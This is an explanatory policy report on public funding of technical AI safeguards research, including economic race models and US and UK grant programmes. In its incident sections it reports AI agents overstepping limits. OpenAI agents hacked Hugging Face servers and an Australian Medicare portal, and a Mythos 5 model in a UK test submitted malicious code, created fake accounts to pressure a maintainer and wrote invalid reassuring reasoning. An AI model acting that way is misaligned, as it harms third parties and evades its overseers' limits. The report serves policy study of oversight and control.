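# Investment in Technical AI Safeguards Research as a National Security Priority

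## What is safeguards research, and why do governments treat it as a security matter?

Safeguards research is technical research to prevent or limit severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, people who steal or tamper with it, or the system's own unintended behaviour. Universities, non-profit institutes, government laboratories and AI companies do this research. Several governments now pay for some of it and increasingly give national security as the reason.

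Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on text and practice tasks. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, as they do with ordinary software, so they cannot look it up in the code. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the behaviour of any given system hard to predict.

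US documents from late 2026 use another name for AI. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the definition of AI already in US law, and that some agencies still mix the two terms.

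### Where the field begins and ends

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The Action Plan calls for investment in new paradigms that would advance what AI can do and, in the next passage, for investment in understanding and controlling it. Capability and safeguards research have different purposes, but a single experiment can serve both, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents and also improves the product. As a rough test, a funder can ask whether a project would still be worth paying for if it left the model's abilities unchanged. Protecting weights from theft easily passes this test, but improving a model's general reasoning in the hope that this will lead it to behave better probably doesn't.

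Funding safeguards research is also separate from regulating AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the US State Department commissioned and the company Gladstone AI delivered in February 2024, lists research funding separately from a new regulator with licensing powers. A government can want to fund the research without wanting a new regulator. In 2025, Trump's officials set out plans to remove AI rules and fund safeguards research in the same document. Regulation depends on research more than research depends on regulation, because a rule that requires developers to pass a safety test is meaningless until someone has developed a good test.

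Work on AI's other social effects, such as lost jobs or biased decisions, also falls outside the definition. These effects may be very large, but they call for economists, lawyers and sociologists more than computer scientists, and US officials assigned the study of labour-market effects to a research hub under the Department of Labor. If some safeguards budgets included retraining for redundant office workers and others didn't, they would be impossible to compare.

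### Three routes to severe harm

Misuse means that a person uses a working model for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen. A 2026 incident provides useful evidence about this risk, although it involved no malicious user. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported a cyberattack on its systems that no human hacker was directing. Within days OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own models, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78*. The models were working as agents, acting through software tools over many steps. They ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). A model with that ability would be dangerous if a criminal could get it without its safeguards. The incident does not show how well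 the safeguards on public versions hold.

Theft is dangerous because a model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model and can try to train away its safeguards. Sabotage means tampering with a model or its training so that it fails, or obeys someone else, when the attacker chooses. Harris and colleagues warned that poor security at the leading companies could let an adversary steal the most advanced systems and turn them against the United States. Shaun Ee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, thought sabotage would be even worse than the theft of an expensive investment. The evidence from 2026 is thinner for theft and sabotage. International Business Times reported that in the Hugging Face affair, the agents also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (in computing, usually passwords and access keys). That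 is a sign of weak internal defences at a leading company, though not a case of a foreign state stealing a model.

Loss of human control is the least familiar route, but it has the most detailed record for 2026. On 18 June an OpenAI research team set an internal model to research public spending on medicine. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent met repeated blocks, tried other ways to get the information, and gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics, where it read public and non-public files and wrote to the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI's security team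 had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering billions of agent runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, by email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and the portal held statistics. The case is important because nobody had asked the agent to break in. It had been told to do research, and it broke in to get around an obstacle.

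A more serious example comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) dates to July, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Because of the test conditions, nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

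One defence of the model is that it believed the whole scene was simulated and that it was attacking nobody real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, examined this by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the test. The model's written reasoning often described the targets as simulated, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This evidence weakens the defence considerably. It also suggests that bad conduct may be hard to catch by reading a model's reasoning, since the reasoning may contain reassuring but invalid justifications.

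Harris and colleagues used "loss of control" to mean a future system becoming so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it, which is far more extreme than either incident. The two incidents support the more modest claim that current systems sometimes pursue a task past the limits people have set for them, and that the people responsible may find out weeks later.

Researchers have divided the technical work into areas that map only loosely onto these routes.

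| Research area | Meaning | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend | Loss of control |
| Interpretability | The study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does | Loss of control, hidden sabotage |
| AI control | In US government programmes, techniques for making AI systems carry out human intent reliably and for correcting them when they do not | Loss of control |
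| Adversarial robustness | A system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it fail | Misuse, sabotage |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests of whether a model can give material help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Misuse |
| Weight security | Protection of a model's weights from theft and tampering | Theft, sabotage |
| Compute verification | Technical means of checking how AI chips are being used, for instance to confirm that an agreed limit is kept | Any of the three, by way of agreements |

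The British test shows that a tool designed for one kind of risk can produce evidence about another. AISI was running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is a tool against misuse, and obtained evidence about alignment.

### Why the money has to come early

Preparedness means having methods, tools and trained people ready before a dangerous capability or failure appears. A method has to go from an idea to a small experiment, then to a trial on a frontier model, then to something engineers can run every day, and the people who do this work need years of training beforehand. Suppose the whole path takes five years, and convincing proof of a danger arrives one year before the danger does. A government that waits for the proof gets its tools four years late. Starting earlier means spending while experts still disagree about whether the danger is real, and some of the money will go to problems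 that never arise.

Harris and colleagues accepted that the timing and degree of the risk are highly uncertain. They treated this uncertainty as a reason to leave a wide margin of safety, because the worst outcomes would be extreme and irreversible. They also worried that AI was moving fast enough for events to overtake ordinary policymaking. Besides research, they wanted warning indicators, contingency plans and training for officials, which a government can have much sooner than a new scientific method.

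Early safeguards research may become obsolete. Developers change how they build models, and a technique developed for one generation can be useless on the next, so a funder might learn more per dollar by waiting. The case for waiting depends on what the money pays for. A technique fitted to the internals of one model design could become outdated quickly, but secure hardware should last longer, and trained researchers can move to new problems.

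The two incidents suggest how much it matters to be prepared. AISI published experiments on replicas of its test about three months after the incident. It already had the staff, access to models and testing environment, and an agency that had started hiring in July would probably not have had results by October. In Australia, OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI safety institute, according to Information Age.

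### How safeguards became a security matter

The connection with national security predates all of these incidents and began with a concern about whether the military could use AI systems that were unreliable. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and its final report, published in March 2021, was largely about staying ahead of China. The commission treated unreliable models as a security problem because the country's own side couldn't use them. It wanted soldiers and analysts to have "justified confidence" in AI systems, and recommended more federal research on making those systems secure and robust.

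The Gladstone plan of 2024 instead based its case on the dangers of AI. Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months on it and consulted more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI laboratories. They compared the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction and named weaponisation and loss of control as the two main threats. They argued that competition was pushing companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety, so technical safeguards were falling behind. They therefore asked the government to directly fund research on AI safety and security, including alignment methods that would still work on artificial general intelligence, which they defined as systems able to outperform humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. They asked for safety and security standards under the same heading. The executive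 summary does not specify an amount of funding.

In the plan, interim safeguards and export controls on the AI supply chain also came before research, to stabilise development and gain time. The plan was advice from a contractor and, according to its title page, its views are not those of the State Department.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, made part of the argument about AI's dangers official policy. It made the AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their frontier models for safety testing. It also gave intelligence and energy officials a role in testing for cyber and nuclear risks.

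The Action Plan of July 2025 again argued for safeguards research on the grounds of usefulness. It said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and that breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. It recommended a technology development programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, to be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, together with the National Science Foundation and the testing institute, by then named CAISI. AI Forge, which funds university research on safeguards, has the same three partners. The plan also called for a coming national research strategy to prioritise the three topics, and for a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

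The argument a government accepts affects which research it has reason to fund. The usefulness argument covers research that makes a military system dependable. It gives much less reason to study how to restrain a system far more capable than anything the armed forces now want to use, or how two rival states could check each other's chips. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS made a related complaint when the plan appeared, saying that its focus on beating foreign rivals played down the danger to all sides from powerful AI systems outside any human's control. They suggested that the United States and China might need common guardrails.

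Of these four documents, only the Action Plan clearly guides US policy at the end of 2026. The commission and Gladstone gave advice, which never had legal force. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the 2024 memorandum, but that did not by itself cancel the memorandum. However, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating the Biden administration's harmful AI policies and lists the Action Plan among his own, so the memorandum looks like a weak basis for new spending.

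One weakness of the Action Plan is that it only makes recommendations. In July 2025, Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders issued with it dealt only with promoting American AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too. Some did on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The order directs agencies to strengthen AI-enabled cyber defences and work with industry on secure deployment (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). It also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. The testing institute has been renamed twice and is now called CAISSI. It had no basis in statute when the Action Plan came out, and IAPS researchers were urging Congress to provide one.

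Other governments have moved the same way. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Australia relied largely on its security agencies to respond to the Medicare breach. Albanese's taskforce included the national cybersecurity coordinator, the country's AI safety institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence. The breach also strengthened the government's case for the dedicated AI safety legislation it plans to introduce in 2027.

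## Why might companies and donors fund too little of it?

The economic case for government funding of safeguards research depends on showing that, on their own, companies would spend less than the public would want, and that donors cannot make up the difference. The companies that build frontier models know them best and could lose a great deal from an accident, so they might pay for the research anyway. If they did, public money might merely replace theirs, which is why a danger to national security does not automatically justify it.

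### Why a developer stops short

Knowledge about safety is a public good: any number of people can use it at once, and it is hard to exclude anyone once it is public. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a way to detect when a model is concealing something, and publishes the method. Its rivals can adopt it for almost nothing, so the company pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before, and a disaster at a rival may hurt the company too.

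Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund this research, argues in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* that the research is a collective good the market will not supply fast enough. ARI also blames the exceptional difficulty of the research, but this argument is weaker because companies often take on very hard research when they expect to keep the profits.

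A developer also bears only part of the harm it may cause. Economists call the rest an externality. If a company worth $200 billion releases a model that helps someone do $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most $200 billion, even if a court holds it fully responsible. The other $800 billion falls on people who had no say in how much the company spent on safety.

Competition adds to the problem when the first company to reach some capability takes most of the reward. If a company tests one model for three more months, the staff and chips it uses for testing are unavailable for building the next model.

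A small example shows how these pressures combine. Firms A and B are racing for a prize worth $100 billion, and each can work carefully or fast. At equal speeds they have equal chances, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each firm that works fast adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which nobody wins the prize and each firm loses $20 billion of its existing business. If A works fast and B carefully, A can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion = $70 billion. The same arithmetic gives the other results, in billions of dollars:

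| | B works carefully | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 70 |
| **A works fast** | A 70, B 16 | A 36, B 36 |

Whatever B does, A expects more by working fast. If B works fast too, A expects $36 billion instead of $16 billion, and if B doesn't, $70 billion instead of $50 billion. B is in the same position, so both work fast and expect $36 billion each, although both would prefer the $50 billion each could expect if neither did. Their race raises the chance of disaster from zero to 20%. If a disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion, the race costs the public an expected $200 billion, which neither firm has a financial reason to consider.

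Liability could change the firms' choice, but only if each stood to lose more than $220 billion in a disaster, over twice the value of the prize, and believed that someone would collect the money. Research could also change it if a new method made careful work so much quicker that a careful firm beat a fast one 45% of the time instead of 20%. Each firm would then earn more by working carefully, whatever its rival did, and its expected gain would rise from $36 billion to $50 billion. But if the method cost $20 billion to develop, neither firm would pay for it alone, because its own gain would be only $14 billion. Together they would gain $28 billion, and the public would avoid its expected loss of $200 billion. These figures are invented, and if speed gave a small enough advantage, the firms would choose careful work anyway.

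### What the formal models add

Economists have modelled races like this since 1979, beginning with work on patents, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety caused by competition as a familiar mechanism. The newer models are most useful for deciding what a government should do about it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows development. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

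When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of subsidies depends on the same threshold. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms they can also make it safer, because each can spend on both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they raise the risk. A government that gave free computing to every developer could therefore do harm. In the two-firm example, a firm that slows down alone loses ground, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their model that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down as well.

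Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, looked more closely at cheaper computing. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. A disaster wipes out the prize and may impose a further cost on every developer. Two formulas describe what the computing buys:

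- performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with computing. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Safety rises by about 19% if θ is 0.5 but falls by about 29% if θ is 2. If developers are identical, cheaper computing for all of them improves safety only when θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this case.

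When one developer is ahead and more capable systems are much harder to make safe, subsidizing the weaker developer brings the rivals closer together and gives both reason to cut corners. Subsidizing the leader does less damage because it relieves some of the pressure on the leader. In one illustration, where the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is high. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes a disaster very unlikely but leaves one dominant company, and Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about moderate subsidies from such extreme cases. They solved the model numerically at many settings and did not give a general proof.

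In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Players in a simplified game are a poor stand-in for a company's board, but the finding gives some reason to pay attention to the developer in second place and to doubt that widening the leader's advantage is safe.

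None of this is a direct argument against funding safeguards research. The subsidy that Jensen and colleagues studied lowers the price of computing, and developers can use the extra computing to go faster. A grant for safety methods that anyone may use is more like an increase in A for every developer. Developers might respond by spending less of their own money on safety, but the grant does not directly fund faster development.

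### The case that the market already pays

Many customers regard safety as part of the product, although most race models treat it as something that slows developers down. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent may ignore instructions or leak data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Companies already fund alignment and interpretability research, and their researchers can work on unreleased models that outsiders may never see. On this view, a government that funded the same work would be paying for worse research than companies would do anyway.

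Tsoy (2026) gives this view a formal basis in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the system gives bad advice, the agencies bear the cost and the supplier does not. The supplier and the businesses can both reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The supplier invests first and then bargains with each business over the fee it will charge. The businesses add their own safety training and compete for customers.

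Competition between the businesses generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which is a gain for that business but only a transfer within the industry. In one example, five businesses do their own safety training, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the accident costs that training can remove. Tsoy's formulas then put the level they aim for about 53% above the level that maximises combined profit. But more competition does not always increase safety, because it also cuts the profits that pay for the investment.

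The supplier's safety work benefits every business that uses its model, but the supplier captures only part of that value when it bargains over fees, so it may invest too little. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more safety work, but this doesn't happen because each negotiates its fee separately. This is the same public-good problem, and it arises here even though customers care about safety.

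Tsoy compares three remedies. Audits that enforce a high enough minimum level of safety raise investment without a subsidy, but they reduce profits, and very strict ones could drive the supplier out of the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise investment and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the government has to pay for them. The comparison assumes perfect enforcement, which favours audits and fines. Tsoy also finds that when the supplier does more safety work, the businesses do less, but the total never falls.

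The model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. This limits how well it can answer the security argument, because customers pay to avoid failures that they can notice and that would hurt them. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicts that business and government buyers will be more cautious than consumers. Consumers often cannot judge a model's safety, and some of the risk falls on other people. When a company uses its own models internally, there is no outside customer. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach was an internal model, and according to ARI, the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. In both cases, no buyer could insist on better safeguards.

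The same reasoning gives a rough ranking of the research areas, based on a judgement about who would pay for each and not on how valuable the work is.

| Research area | Commercial demand | What companies have reason to pay for | What they are likely to leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | High for current products | Models that follow instructions and avoid embarrassing errors | Methods for systems too capable for people to check |
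| Adversarial robustness | Fairly high | Defences against attacks on customers | Defences against rare attacks that mainly harm outsiders |
| Weight security | Fairly high | Protection from criminals and commercial rivals | Protection from a determined foreign state |
| AI control | Moderate | Oversight of agents that customers use | Oversight of internal agents, where it slows research |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Finding and fixing faults in products | Slow basic science whose results anyone can use |
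| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Low | Tests that reassure buyers or regulators | Independent tests that might delay a release |
| Compute verification | Very low | Little, without a law or treaty | Most of it, since governments are the main users |

Alignment is the hardest case for a public funder because the term covers both work that companies will do anyway and work that no current customer needs. A grant programme for "alignment" could easily pay for the first kind instead of the second.

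### What companies and donors spend

Company figures are hard to compare. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%.

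The 6% is one company's estimate of its own work in one week. It covers computing but not salaries, so it may understate work that needs many people and few chips. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, and expects its numbers would change if the industry agreed to slow down.

A chart in R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If safety's share of that money matched its 6% share of computing in one July week, the company would have spent about $580 million on safety in six months. This is only a rough guide because the two shares may differ, but it makes it hard to argue that companies neglect safety altogether. The other 94% of computing also matters, because much of it helps build the more capable models that safeguards have to work on.

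Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's list of ten main points from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), covers cash, profits and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, but does not give the share spent on safety.

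Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading of the filing, Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own and expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. That is close to what the two-firm example predicts for a company that would prefer a safer race but cannot hold its competitors to one.

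Donors do not need to make a profit, so they can pay for a public good that companies neglect. But each donor also benefits when someone else pays, and none can order a company to open its models to outside researchers. ARI considers philanthropic funding limited in amount and breadth but gives no figure. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major donor to the field, issued a single call for technical safety research proposals, on which it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of more than $40 million a day on research and development. Donors of this size can still make a large difference to work that has no commercial buyer, such as compute verification, but they cannot pay for many experiments at the scale of a frontier model.

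## What do governments fund now, and how much do they spend?

Governments spend little on safeguards research, and most of the funding is recent. Britain appears to spend the most among governments that publish budgets. The United States has the most detailed research agenda, in a programme called AI Forge, but the programme had no publicly known grantee more than a year after the White House recommended it. Several other governments have institutes that cost a few million dollars a year.

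### AI Forge and its 15 challenges

AI Forge, which grew out of the Action Plan, pays university teams for short, fast research projects on AI for national security. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university science, run it in collaboration with CAISSI. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, justifies the programme on the grounds that companies neglect the problems that military use raises because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

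Eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discussed those problems at a workshop in January 2026. On 1 June DARPA published 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas.

| Interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | Build models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
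| Trace failures that emerge only after many steps, without seeing inside the model | Keep a verifiable record of where each part of a system came from | Defend against attackers who probe a system and adapt |
| Automate explanations without making them misleading | Confine agents securely, with limits on what they can do and reach | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker has taken over some of them |
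| Reconstruct why an agent took a series of actions | Correct or pause an agent while it is working | Protect systems that keep learning while in use |
| Evaluate AI-generated science that exceeds human expertise | Predict from tests how an agent will behave in real use | Measure robustness well enough to support certification |

Several of these are directly relevant to the incidents of 2026. DARPA wants designers of confinement systems to assume that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, an assumption that would have been justified for the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. DARPA also accepts that checking every action in advance would make agents too slow, so it suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and using later monitoring and statistical audits for the rest.

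The list still reflects what the armed forces want to use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to address the weaknesses. Another funder might first have asked whether anyone should deploy such systems. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), states the working hypothesis that this research can speed the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

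None of the 15 challenges addresses the theft of model weights, verifying how another country uses its chips, or testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Loss of control gets more attention than one might expect from the Action Plan's emphasis on usefulness. DARPA says it wants to lay the groundwork for human control over future, more capable systems, and the challenge on uncertainty covers models that learn a goal their developers didn't intend.

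### The second cycle

DARPA planned to update the challenges every six months. For the second cycle, in autumn 2026, it reduced them to nine and added a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence needed to keep trusting a system for a particular mission. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, published by the company that operates the programme's website, lists them:

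- **Interpretability:** predict emerging failures; establish what caused them.
- **AI control:** keep agents within authorised bounds; verify that people can still steer them as objectives and conditions change; control AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own.
- **Adversarial robustness:** protect a mission against adversaries who adapt; keep AI secure and available through an attack or disruption.
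- **AI assurance:** verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date.

The main addition is the challenge on autonomous research. In June, DARPA mentioned an AI scientist going rogue only as one reason to build better confinement. DARPA also moved the evaluation of AI-generated science from interpretability to assurance, where it fits better. Systems that keep learning in use and groups of cooperating agents no longer have their own challenges, although the broader headings could cover both.

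Frequent revision keeps the agenda relevant to current models. It also makes planning harder for universities, which may hire a doctoral student for five years to work on a problem that is dropped from the list after six months. Unsuccessful teams can apply again, but only with ideas that match the new challenges.

### The size of the grants and the wait for them

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, lists project budgets of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for up to one year, with several awards a year. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Applicants estimated their computing needs separately, so the full cost of a project could exceed the cap.

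DARPA's notice gives no total for the programme. If "several" means five to ten awards, the programme would spend between $3.75 million and $30 million a year at the stated range, excluding computing costs. Even $30 million is less than Anthropic spent on research and development on an average day in the first half of 2026.

Each university may submit only one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. A governing council chooses some teams to present their ideas and then selects the winners, and the non-profit Riverside Research negotiates their contracts. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and national laboratories cannot take part. Winners should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which fits the economic case for public funding.

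Nearly 130 universities replied to DARPA's notice within three weeks. If each entered one abstract and ten won, about 8% would succeed.

The funding has moved much more slowly than the field it is meant to help study. The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The workshop came about six months later, and the notice to universities more than ten months after the plan. On 26 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, GovSignals' website still showed zero active projects. No public notice of a first award had appeared by early December, so the wait may have passed sixteen months. Projects last a year, so a team that started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2027, almost two and a half years after the plan's recommendation.

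Some of that time went on work that a new programme needs, such as agreeing on the problems and finding an organisation to handle contracts. But another federal programme, the Genesis Mission, moved faster. It applies AI to scientific research and had a first-year group of 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department could use its existing national laboratories and grant offices, while AI Forge had to build a new forum first.

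### CAISSI and the money before Congress

CAISSI's budget is modest for a centre that is supposed to examine frontier models. For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also directed up to $10 million to expanding NIST's AI work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed the spending law on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

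The $10 million may be part of the $55 million, so adding the two amounts could count it twice. The $10 million is also a ceiling, so NIST could comply and spend less. Assuming each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 researchers and leave nothing for computing. It is roughly half of one per cent of NIST's total budget that year, which was about $1.85 billion.

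Fiscal year 2027 began with a stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies near their previous spending levels and prevents them from starting new programmes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027, almost six months into the year. CAISSI is unlikely to get a larger budget before then unless Congress makes an exception.

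Full-year proposals could cut funding for the wider research system. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, reports in its *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% less than in 2026. The president had asked for a cut of nearly 55%, according to the same analysis. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the bill's funding for NIST research and measurement at $725 million, excluding local projects chosen by members of Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* includes AI among the fields in which senators want NSF and NIST to support research.

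These totals cover whole agencies, but they matter for safeguards research because AI Forge depends on university departments that NSF helps to sustain. A computer science department that wins a $1.5 million project but loses $3 million in ordinary grants may end up with fewer people able to do the work.

A separate bill, proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISSI in law and authorise funding for it. The House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the centre harder for a later administration to close. But authorisation only permits spending, so the centre would still need an appropriation every year.

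The annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of advanced AI. The committee is a planning body that can influence later Pentagon spending, but it does not fund research itself.

Before AI Forge, NSF opened a $20 million programme in 2023 called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by the donor Open Philanthropy. Its first round of grants totalled $10.9 million. The programme showed that NSF can run a competition on AI safety, but it was very small relative to the foundation's overall budget.

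### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) costs about £66 million a year, which covers staff, model testing, its own research and grants to outsiders. Its smaller schemes include a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offers researchers up to £200,000 each for work on safeguards and control.

The Alignment Project is AISI's main grant programme. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and access to Amazon's cloud computing. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. Canada's institute, several companies and private donors also support the fund, so only part of the £27 million belongs in a total for British public spending. Some of AISI's share may already be in its annual budget, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

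The Alignment Project opened a week after the Action Plan came out and had its first grantees within seven months. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because AISI announced its programme when it was ready to take applications, while the White House was recommending one that nobody had yet designed. If the American count starts with DARPA's notice of June 2026, only six months had passed by December, so most of the known delay came before DARPA had asked universities for anything.

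Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrows much of its approach from DARPA, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. Researchers try to describe mathematically the setting in which an AI system will operate, and then to prove that the system's proposed actions stay within acceptable limits. The programme concentrates on this one approach, whereas the Alignment Project spreads its money over dozens. The £59 million covers several years, and over four years it would come to about £15 million a year.

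### Other governments

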